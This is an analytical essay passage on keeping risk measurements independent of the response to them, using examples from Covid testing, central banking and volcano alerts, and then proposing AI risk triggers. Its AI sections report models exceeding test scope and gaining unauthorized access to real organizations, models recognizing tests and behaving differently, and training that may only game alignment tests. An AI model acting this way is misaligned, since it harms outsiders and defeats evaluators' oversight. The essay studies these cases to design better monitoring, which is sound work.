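Government action is also the right trigger for an assessment when a company wants to track its legal exposure. Mondaq reports that on 29 August 2026 the AI Office asked more than 30 companies for details of their training data and compliance with copyright law. Each company had good reason to consult its lawyers that day, even though the request contained no evidence that its models were dangerous.

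## How can a risk be measured independently of the response?

Anyone who doesn't want to wait for a government to act needs another way to tell how large a danger is. An independent measurement, M, has to meet two conditions. It must change when the underlying risk, R, changes, and at any given level of risk it must not depend on the response, D, or the action threshold, c. We can write this as

M = g(R) + e,

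where g(R) rises with R, and e is measurement error that neither the response nor the threshold can influence. A fire brigade's call-outs meet the first condition, because they rise with the number of fires, but fail the second. A smoke alarm with a dead battery meets the second but fails the first.

The response can still affect the risk measure M by changing the danger itself. If a regulator grounds a faulty drone and the risk of an accident falls, M should fall too. The regulator can also base its decisions on M. If it does, its decisions will reflect the errors in M, so they will be correlated with M even among equally dangerous drones. This correlation doesn't spoil the measurement, because M influences the decisions and not the other way round.

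### Comparing two regulators

Suppose two drone regulators, A and B, have each reviewed 100 models and restricted 20, so counting restrictions shows no difference between them. A laboratory then crash-tests all 200 models and scores their danger on a scale from roughly 0 to 100. The scores show that A restricted every model above 80 and B every model above 50. An analyst can now compare the two thresholds, which she could not have inferred from the decisions alone.

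The scores also show that A's drones were much more dangerous than B's. If each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20, the average is about 63 for A's models and 33 for B's. With B's threshold, A would have restricted about 75 of its models instead of 20. With A's threshold, B would have restricted about one. The regulators restricted equal numbers of models because A also tolerated much more danger, which happened to offset the difference between the drones.

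The scores don't explain why A acts so late. A may accept more danger than B, or it may underestimate the danger. To find out which, the analyst would have to ask A for its own estimates, as Manski recommends.

Real tests also have errors. Suppose the laboratory's scores scatter around the true danger with a standard deviation of 10. No single score then separates the restricted models from the rest, so the analyst looks for the score at which a regulator restricts half the models. That score is about 84 for A and 54 for B. Both estimates are too high because most models are safer than the threshold, so a score of 80, for example, more often comes from a safer model that scored too high than from a more dangerous one that scored too low. The gap between the regulators is still 30 points.

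Errors that differ between the two countries are more serious. If B's models went to a second laboratory whose gentler test scores everything 30 points lower, the two regulators actually have the same threshold. Testing more drones in the same way would never reveal this, so the laboratories would have to test some of the same models. The acceptable amount of error depends on how the measurement is used. For example, the supervisor who combined inspections with share prices needed the inspectors' error to stay below half the value of a rescue.

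### Testing people at random

England had two measures of Covid-19 infection, which diverged when the government changed its testing policy. NHS Test and Trace, the national testing service, counted people with a recorded positive test, so its count depended on who could get a test and who chose to take one. The Office for National Statistics ran the Infection Survey. *Improving the representativeness of UK's national COVID-19 Infection Survey through spatio-temporal regression* explains that the survey followed a random sample of the population and tested them at fixed intervals, whether or not they had symptoms.

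On 24 February 2022 the government ended the legal duty to isolate after a positive test, and on 1 April it ended free testing for most people. The table combines figures from NHS Test and Trace (2022), ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey headline results, UK* (2022) and two later editions of ONS's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Infection Survey, UK* (2022). The weeks in each row overlap but don't match exactly.

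| Time in 2022 | People recorded positive in the week | People infected, survey estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | 1,328,356 | 3,735,000 |
| End of March | 543,028 | 4,141,600 |
| Mid-April | 161,472 | 3,218,700 |

Between early January and the end of March, recorded cases fell by 59 percent while estimated infections rose by 11 percent. Over the whole period, recorded cases fell by 88 percent and estimated infections by only 14 percent. The number of people tested each week fell by 82 percent, from 8.3 million to 1.5 million. Testing less means missing cases, as the statistician Kevin McConway pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to latest data from the ONS COVID-19 Infection Survey* (2022).

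The first column is the number of people who tested positive during a week, while the second estimates how many would have tested positive at a given time, including people infected a week or more earlier. Recorded cases therefore tend to rise and fall sooner, which explains some of the change in the ratio between January, when the wave was growing, and April, when it was shrinking. But recorded cases fell from 36 to 5 for every 100 estimated infections, and timing alone can't plausibly explain a sevenfold drop.

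Dividing cases by the number of people tested doesn't solve the problem. The share of tested people who were positive was 16 percent in early January, 18 percent at the end of March and 11 percent in mid-April. NHS Test and Trace had stopped publishing a combined rate for rapid and laboratory tests in January 2021, because the two probably have different positivity rates and the mix of them kept changing.

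A random sample can also show how much of the danger the authorities are detecting. *Dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 infection hospitalisation and infection fatality ratios over 23 months* (Eales, Haw and colleagues, 2023) used REACT-1, a second English survey, to measure infections. REACT-1 tested between 95,000 and 175,000 randomly chosen people in each of 19 rounds. The paper compared the survey's results with recorded cases and estimated that official testing found 28 percent of infections from May to December 2020, 58 percent in the first half of 2021 and 34 percent from September 2021 to March 2022.

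The share of infections recorded as cases had risen from about 20 to about 30 percent in the summer of 2020, when England extended testing from mainly clinical settings to the wider community. That increase would raise recorded cases by half even if the number of infections stayed the same. These percentages are based on the assumptions that people test positive for 14 days on average and that the swab detects 79 percent of infections. Eales and colleagues acknowledge that new variants and vaccination probably changed both how long people test positive and how many infections the swab detects.

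*Point prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infection in Sweden at six time points* similarly found about the same level of infection in April and December 2020, although the authorities recorded roughly ten times as many cases in December.

Testing numbers could also influence the response. Under England's system of local restrictions, the government considered data such as each area's weekly number of positive tests, according to *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*. An area that tested twice as many people as its neighbor could therefore look more dangerous and face stricter rules, even if both had the same level of infection.

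Random surveys also have weaknesses. ONS left out hospitals and care homes, where infection rates were likely to differ, and the swab may have missed between 2 and 15 percent of infections. The epidemiologist Paul Hunter told the Science Media Centre that the results ran two to three weeks behind new infections, partly because people stay positive for about 11 days. In July 2022 the survey moved to online or telephone questionnaires and swabs sent mostly by post, and ONS had to check whether the new method changed the results.

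Governments also decide whether such surveys continue. Government policy hadn't biased REACT-1's readings, but the survey published its last results in April 2022, after the government withdrew its funding.

Sampling works best for common dangers. When 1 person in 17 is infected, a sample of 150,000 will include thousands of cases. If a product has a fault that affects 1 user in a million, a sample of the same size has an 86 percent chance of containing no cases.

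### Measuring before anyone acts

Another way to keep the response from affecting the measurement is to measure the risk before the response begins. Researchers did this when they re-evaluated Epic's sepsis model using only the scores from before clinicians' first orders. This method requires a response with a clear starting time. If drone makers withdraw their worst drones because they expect a ban, a measurement taken the day before the ban already includes part of its effect.

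A forecaster can estimate what would happen if nobody responded. The drone insurers, for instance, could publish the number of accidents they would expect if the regulator did nothing. A serious fault in a drone model would then raise the forecast even if everyone expected the regulator to ground that model.

For years the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank made forecasts of this type, projecting inflation on the assumption that their own interest rates would stay unchanged. If a projection showed inflation of 3 percent in two years, against a target of 2 percent, readers could see that the bank would probably have to raise rates. In Woodford's algebra, the forecaster sets the effect of policy, u, to zero and publishes the whole pressure, s. If the pressure is 6 points, the forecast is 6 however strongly the bank intends to react.

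Economists objected that a forecast assuming an unchanged interest rate still partly reflects the response investors expect. Its inputs include exchange rates and bond yields, which already reflect expected interest rates, so the forecast combines two incompatible assumptions. They also objected that in many economic models, a central bank that held its rate fixed indefinitely would make inflation rise or fall without limit, or leave it undetermined, so the assumption makes sense only over a short horizon.

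Such forecasts are also difficult to check. If the bank raises rates and inflation comes in at 2 percent, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have reached 3. We can compare the forecasts with outcomes only for periods when the bank left rates alone, and those may be unusually calm. The judge example has the same selective labels problem.

The Riksbank stopped assuming a constant interest rate in 2005, and the European Central Bank did the same in 2006. Both instead used the interest rates that markets expected. This makes the inflation forecast more realistic, but, like the private forecasts discussed earlier, it can hide the pressure on inflation if investors expect the bank to control it. A bank can publish both types of forecast if it labels them clearly.

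### Giving the measurement to someone else

An authority can also have the risk measured by people who don't decide on the response. In the United Kingdom, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre sets the national threat level for international terrorism. Its counterterrorism analysts come from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments. The five levels run from "low" to "critical" and describe how likely an attack is. Ministers, police and building owners then decide how to respond.

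On 23 May 2017, the day after a suicide bombing at the Manchester Arena, JTAC raised the threat level from "severe" to "critical", and the prime minister authorized soldiers to guard key sites. Four days later JTAC lowered the level back to "severe". The levels describe how likely an attack is, not whether soldiers are deployed, so a minister who thinks a deployment is too expensive can end it without JTAC having to lower the threat level.

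This separation keeps the minister's threshold out of the measurement, but the response can still affect it in other ways. JTAC relies on intelligence, and agencies that investigate more people are likely to find more plots, just as police find more crime where they patrol. Analysts also know that raising the level will be costly and alarming, which could make them hesitate. Another problem is that the level rarely changes. It stayed at "severe" or "critical" from August 2014 to November 2019, so for more than five years it gave little indication of whether the danger was rising or falling. Outsiders can't tell whether the threat was steady or the scale was too coarse to show changes.

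Volcanologists have argued about how far to separate describing a hazard from recommending a response. Some want an alert level to describe only what the volcano is doing, since scientists have no special authority over evacuations. Others think an alert level is of little use to residents unless it tells them what to do.

New Zealand's volcanic alert levels describe what the volcano is doing, with levels 1 and 2 for unrest and levels 3 to 5 for eruptions of increasing size. On 18 November 2019, scientists raised Whakaari, also called White Island, from level 1 to level 2. Tour companies continued to take visitors there, and an eruption on 9 December killed 22 people. Scientists could not have used the alert level to give a stronger warning, because it could not go above 2 until an eruption began. A level that only describes the volcano's activity can be independent of the response and still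 give little information about the danger to people who are about to visit.

Japan's volcanic alert levels are tied to actions. Level 5 means "evacuate", and level 3 means "do not approach the volcano". Residents know what is expected of them, but the level depends partly on where people live. That isn't a fault in itself, because the danger to people is greater near a town. The circularity starts if officials put off level 5 because an evacuation would be expensive. Tying levels to actions also doesn't make them more accurate. Mount Ontake was at level 1 when it erupted in September 2014, leaving 63 people dead or missing.

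A descriptive scale can still depend on the response. The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed scientists at five volcano observatories run by the US Geological Survey and reported in 2013 that they negotiated over social as well as environmental risks when deciding whether to change an alert level. The level therefore partly reflected the scientists' own threshold for action. Authorities can reduce this influence by publishing instructions separately from the alert level, so that raising the level doesn't automatically trigger an evacuation.

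### When the response belongs in the measure

Economists who study currency crises instead include the response in their measure. Suppose investors sell a currency so heavily that it would lose 10 percent of its value if the central bank did nothing. The bank sells $9 billion of its foreign reserves to buy the currency, each billion prevents a fall of 1 percentage point, and the currency loses only 1 percent. An economist who looked only at the exchange rate would see little pressure on the currency that month. To find the size of the attack, the economist has to add the 9 percentage points the bank prevented to the 1 point the currency lost.

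Let P be the pressure, x the reserves sold and η (eta) the fall that each unit of sales prevents. The currency then falls by P − ηx, and

(P − ηx) + ηx = P.

The sum is the same however much the bank decides to sell, so the measure doesn't depend on the response even though it includes it. This works only if the economist knows η. If the economist estimated η at 0.5 when its true value was 1, the measured pressure would be 5.5 percent instead of 10, and it would fall further the harder the bank defended the currency.

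Choosing the weights is therefore the hardest part. The first exchange market pressure index, which Lance Girton and Don Roper published in 1977, added the currency's percentage change to the change in reserves as a percentage of the monetary base (cash plus banks' deposits at the central bank). That assumes reserve sales worth 1 percent of the base offset a 1 percent fall in the currency in every country and every year. Diana Weymark later estimated the weight on reserves from an economic model, so the accuracy of her index depends on the model.

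Barry Eichengreen, Andrew Rose and Charles Wyplosz avoided the need for a model in the 1990s. They also added interest rates, because a central bank can defend its currency by making it more rewarding to hold. In simplified form, their index is

EMP = Δe/σₑ − Δf/σ_f + Δi/σᵢ,

where Δe is the percentage rise in the price of foreign currency, Δf is the percentage change in reserves and Δi is the change in the interest rate. Each σ is the standard deviation of that component in the past. Dividing by it stops the most volatile component from dominating the index.

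Suppose the standard deviations are 2 percent for the exchange rate, 5 percent for reserves and 0.5 points for the interest rate.

| | Rise in price of foreign currency | Fall in reserves | Rise in interest rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank lets the currency fall | 10% | 0% | 0 points | 5 |
| Bank defends the currency | 1% | 10% | 1.25 points | 0.5 + 2 + 2.5 = 5 |

The index treats the two attacks as equal, although the exchange rate moved ten times as much in one as in the other. This equality depends on the convention of dividing each change by its standard deviation, which measures how much something usually moves, not how much pressure it absorbs. The weights also depend on past policy. If the first country begins to hold its exchange rate almost fixed, the standard deviation may shrink from 2 to 0.2 percent. A fall of 1 percent then adds 5 to the index instead of 0.5, although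 the pressure behind it may be no greater.

The data can also be hard to get because central banks often keep their interventions secret. Eichengreen and Naef assembled new intervention data for the European currency crisis of 1992–93. They used the data to build a daily pressure index and pinpoint when and where the crisis was most severe.

Von Hagen and Ho's index of money market pressure applies the same idea to banks. In von Hagen and Ho (2007), in *Money Market Pressure and the Determinants of Banking Crises*, a banking crisis is a period of excessive demand for liquidity, meaning money that banks can use at once. Banks in trouble need more of it from the central bank, which can either lend it to them or let short-term interest rates rise. The index adds the two possible results:

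MPI = Δγ/σ(Δγ) + Δr/σ(Δr),

where γ is banks' borrowing from the central bank as a share of their deposits and r is the short-term interest rate after inflation. Whichever policy the central bank follows, the demand should show up in one of the terms.

*Identifying Banking Crises Using Money Market Pressure* (Jing, de Haan and colleagues, 2013) revises the index to use interest rates that are not adjusted for inflation, because high inflation can hide a crisis in the original index. In Indonesia in 1997, for example, inflation and interest rates were both high, and only the versions without the inflation adjustment signaled the crisis.

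The revised index also rescales the two weights to add up to one, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Jing and colleagues argue that the rescaling stops the more stable component from driving the index, but it mainly changes how months compare with one another, by lowering the readings from calm periods.

Across 136 countries, the revised index found 54 of the 75 crises on Laeven and Valencia's 2010 list and gave 166 signals that matched no crisis on it. Of those 166, 24 matched crises on Reinhart and Rogoff's list and another 20 matched crises on Caprio and Klingebiel's. Jing and colleagues think most of the signals point to missed crises or less severe banking stress. For example, 4 of Algeria's 17 banks failed in 2005. Their evidence for other signals is much weaker, such as a note that Russia's crisis affected Moldova in 1998.

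The method makes many false alarms unavoidable. A month can count as a crisis if the index is above the 98.5th percentile for that country, which by definition happens in about five months of every 30 years. The index must also rise by at least 5 percent from the month before, but changing this condition made little difference to the results. Even a country with sound banks will therefore usually get a crisis signal eventually. Von Hagen and Ho also chose these cutoffs to fit Caprio and Klingebiel's list as closely as possible, so the index reflects some of the judgment that went into the list.

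An analyst can legitimately count a response when it absorbs a measurable amount of the pressure and the analyst knows how much pressure each unit of the response absorbs. Reserve sales come close to meeting this test. A ban on drones doesn't, because nobody can say how much danger one ban removes, and a regulator can ban a harmless drone. Similarly, a measure of bank losses could include the money a government spends to replace banks' lost capital, but not the mere fact of a rescue. The analyst also has to exclude responses with other purposes. For example, a central bank that raises interest rates to fight inflation will push up both pressure indices even if nobody is attacking the currency and the banks are healthy.

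### A test for any indicator

All these cases suggest asking whether an indicator's reading would change if the authority changed its policy but the danger stayed the same.

| Indicator | Change of policy | Would the reading change? |
|---|---|---|
| Count of drone restrictions | A new minister lowers the threshold | Yes |
| Recorded Covid-19 cases | The government ends free testing | Yes |
| Random infection survey | The government ends free testing | No, if the survey continues |
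| Inflation projection at an unchanged interest rate | The bank decides to react more strongly | Only through market prices used as inputs |
| Alert level tied to evacuation | Officials become more reluctant to evacuate | Yes, if they influence the level |
| Currency pressure index with known conversion rates | The bank defends the currency harder | No |
| Currency pressure index weighted by past volatility | The bank fixes the exchange rate | Yes, once the weights adjust |

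An analyst can sometimes use real data to test whether an indicator measures the risk or the response to it. London Fire Brigade changed its policy on automatic alarms on a single day, when there was no reason to expect a sudden change in the number of fires. An indicator of fire risk that dropped sharply that week was measuring the brigade's response. An indicator that stayed steady might still fail to track the risk, so the analyst also needs to check that it moves when the danger does, for example by seeing whether it rose during a dry summer in which the policy stayed the same.

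## Which measurements of AI risk could serve as independent triggers?

Several organizations publish numbers that bear on the risk from advanced AI, though no single number measures it. A good trigger should give the same reading if policy changes but the danger doesn't. For AI, this has to hold whether the decision-maker is a government or a developer. A government can affect a reading through its laws and the testing it pays for. A developer can affect one by choosing which models outsiders may test, which safeguards stay on, and what the testers may publish.

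### Capability scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason in steps before answering. The group's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174.

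A developer could promise to reassess its models when any model scores, say, 180 on the index. That score doesn't depend on any government decision, but the promise would have to specify an edition of the index, because scores can change between editions. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, whereas the November newsletter gave it 169. If the model hadn't changed, recalculation alone would have moved it past a threshold of 168. An overall score can also hide how well a model performs at the skill that matters for a particular danger. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

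METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March 2026, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long, so METR gave no precise estimates above 16 hours. A trigger set at 40 hours would not have worked that spring, because nobody could tell whether the model had reached it.

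METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also says in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Increasing task length by the same factor doesn't always take the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets triggers at 10, 100 and 1,000 hours shouldn't assume that models will take as long to get from 10 to 100 as from 100 to 1,000.

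### What a capability score leaves out

Capability is only one component of risk. A model that could write a destructive computer worm is dangerous only if either it would do so or someone could get it to, and the safeguards around it would fail. Two models with an ECI of 174 can therefore pose very different risks.

High scores may also exaggerate what models can do outside tests. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on tasks from Epoch's own work, though two of them top the ECI. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes METR's earlier tasks as contrived and its sample of human testers as small and biased.

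METR's new tasks also give reason to doubt AI progress on work that needs judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress is much less doubtful on work that a computer can check. METR (2026) notes that current agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks.

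These criticisms concern how closely the scores follow the danger, not whether policy affects the scores. A score that exaggerates real-world ability will do so whether or not a government acts. A developer can still use it to decide when to reassess a model, but it can't replace the assessment.

### How developers' and governments' decisions affect test scores

Safeguards are a developer's response to risk, and they can change a model's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests of Claude Fable 5. If its safeguards flagged a request sent through Anthropic's API, the model refused to answer. The tester could then count a failure or pass the task to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded this handover on about 8 percent of tasks in its main index.

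Suppose a model solves 75 percent of tasks with its safeguards off, and stricter safeguards make it refuse 8 percent of all tasks, easy and hard alike. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the score falls to 69 percent although the model's ability is the same. If the tester leaves out the refused tasks, models may be scored on different sets of tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that one leaderboard scored GPT-6.2 Astra on all 122 tasks but Fable 5.2 on only 113, because a fallback model had handled the other nine.

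Testing with the safeguards off avoids this, but it needs the developer's permission, which government institutes sometimes get. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, without the safeguards against cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

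AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time, but it no longer does so. Without internet access, a model that tried the same things couldn't reach anyone outside the test, so a count of affected outsiders would fall to zero. A trigger based on such tests should therefore count what the model attempts, under conditions that stay fixed. It also needs more runs, because if 9 of 43 go wrong, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

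An institute also belongs to a government that may be deciding whether to restrict the model. Ministers can cut its budget or change what it tests, just as the UK government ended REACT-1 by withdrawing its funding. The institute also depends on developers for access to their models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that AISI and METR both tested Fable 5.2 before its release. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that outside oversight is voluntary, so a developer could withhold the model that worries it most. A trigger can remove the benefit of withholding a model by treating a missing score as one that has crossed the threshold.

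### Models that recognize tests

Even a tester with full access may not see how a model normally behaves, because a model that recognizes a test may change its behavior to suit what it thinks the tester wants. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

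The resulting error can also make a model look less safe than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often one would misbehave.

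Training can cause a similar error. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has only taught models to game tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a developer responds to a bad score by training on similar tasks until the score improves, its response has changed the measurement but may not have reduced the danger. An outside tester can reduce this problem by keeping some tasks secret.

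### Counting incidents

Incident counts don't depend on how a model behaves in a test. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm can be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could lead to harm. Under these definitions, an event can count as either even if no government responds to it.

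*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) explains that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches the web for media reports. Three other prominent databases, including the AI Incident Database, rely on voluntary submissions from the public. The totals in these four databases therefore depend on what journalists cover and what volunteers submit, as well as on how much harm occurs.

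A law that requires companies to report AI incidents can raise the official count without any change in danger. Suppose AI causes 200 incidents a year and companies voluntarily report one in ten, so the count is 20. If a new law raises the share to six in ten, the count rises to 120. If the government used that count to decide whether it needed a stricter law, the increase caused by the first law would appear to justify the stricter one. Wei and Heim note that companies may not report voluntarily to a regulator that could fine them, so the count can also fall while the danger stays the same.

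Anyone who knew both reporting rates could calculate the true figure, since 20 divided by 0.1 and 120 divided by 0.6 are both 200. For aviation, Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, so there was much less to base such an estimate on.

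A company's own count of incidents depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the search had missed, so the count rose by a third that month without any new incident having occurred.

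*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is good evidence that the count of four is nearly complete. But Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search could have missed any behavior that Claude tends to overlook.

Recent figures on cyberattacks are harder to interpret. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total covers all unauthorized access. Publicity may also have led more companies to look for breaches, and one attack on a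 shared supplier can produce many reports.

Reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain such a large jump within months. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI tools (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The two agencies have different sources and reporting rules, so a change in one country's rules couldn't have produced both findings.

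### What an outside review can confirm

An outside reviewer can consider a model's abilities, behavior and safeguards together. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of the models it had in July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

METR assessed that rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough and not because of their safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect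 a higher risk. Examples that the public version omitted also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, the conclusion becomes less reliable as capability grows. A rise in an outside capability score would therefore be a sensible trigger for repeating the review.

METR's review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions didn't change during the process. But a veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. If five of ten reviews are favorable and developers block four of the other five, readers will see five favorable reviews out of six. Courts have a similar problem when they can observe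 reoffending only among defendants whom judges release.

A second review, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research, involved much better access but many redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, the redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help others speed up too (ETV Bharat's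 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

A review can still work as a trigger under these conditions if the reviewer answers a question fixed in advance, such as whether a model has plausibly crossed a stated threshold. The developer can redact the reasons and still let the reviewer publish a yes or no. The threshold also has to be fixed, because a developer that can change it can put off crossing it. Anthropic's August report, for example, included an updated threshold for automated AI research.

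### A scale of warning levels

In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a scale for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. The levels depend on where warning signs such as deception appear and how much harm follows. The table gives the main conditions.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
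| 0 | No warning signs in research, testing or production |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Multiple production incidents with consistent patterns |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm at scale |

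None of the levels requires a government to pass a law or ban anything, which makes the scale more independent than a count of restrictions. But the top level partly depends on whether corrective measures work. Suppose the same faulty system spreads through two countries. One shuts it down within an hour and stays at level 4, while the other fails to and reaches level 5. The difference reflects how well the countries responded, not how dangerous the system was when it began to spread. Level 5 reasonably describes an emergency, but a government that waited for it before acting might be waiting for someone else's countermeasures to fail.

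Readings at the lower levels depend on monitoring. A company that checks its models' work more closely will find more incidents, which may raise the reading from 2 to 3. Some cases are also hard to place. The AISI test of Claude Mythos 5 was a controlled evaluation, which suggests level 1, but the model's actions affected real organizations.

### Rewriting a trigger

A developer might start by promising to "reassess if a major government restricts a frontier model" (one of the most capable models available). The version below gives three reasons to reassess that don't depend on a government's threshold for acting. The numbers are only examples.

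| Event | What the developer does | How to keep decisions out of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March and 1 September each year | Carries out a full reassessment | Publish the dates in advance |
| An outside tester's score reaches a stated line, or the tester has no access | Reassesses within 30 days | Use the same edition of the test, with safeguards off |
| Three verified incidents in six months in which a model exceeded its authority | Reassesses within 30 days | Have outsiders verify the incidents, and keep the search method fixed |
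| A government restricts a model | Records it in a public log | Note the stated reason and any new evidence |

A fixed timetable can trigger assessments without any judgment about danger. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic already plans a risk report every three to six months, although it can change its policy at any time. A timetable alone is too slow. Newsroom America reports that METR's original data showed task length doubling every four months, and at that pace it would nearly triple in the six months between assessments. An outside score can trigger an earlier assessment, and incidents can reveal behavior that the tests missed. Developers could use Gomez and colleagues' escalation criteria to decide which incidents are serious enough to count.

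Had the new rule applied in 2026, the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would have gone into the log without starting an assessment. The AISI test would have started one, because nine runs went beyond its scope.

A developer that wants government action as a backstop can still let a restriction start an assessment, in addition to logging it.

### Splitting the forecast

The log makes it possible to forecast the danger and the response separately. Suppose forecaster A thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the outside score will cross its line next year. A gives the government a 50 percent chance of acting if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of action is

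0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

Forecaster B also puts the chance that the government will act at 22 percent. B thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the score will cross the line, a 30 percent chance of action if it does and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. If forecasters were asked only whether the government will act, the two forecasts would look identical, although B expects much more capable models and a less responsive government than A does.

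The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The table gives the score for each part. The score for the response uses only the forecast whose condition came true.

| What happens | Overall, A and B | Crossing, A | Crossing, B | Response, A | Response, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score crosses, government acts | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
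| Score crosses, government does nothing | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Score doesn't cross, government acts | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Score doesn't cross, government does nothing | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the score crosses the threshold and the government does nothing, both forecasters get an excellent overall score of 0.05. The separate scores show that A was wrong about the crossing, and that this error didn't show up in the overall score because the government failed to react.

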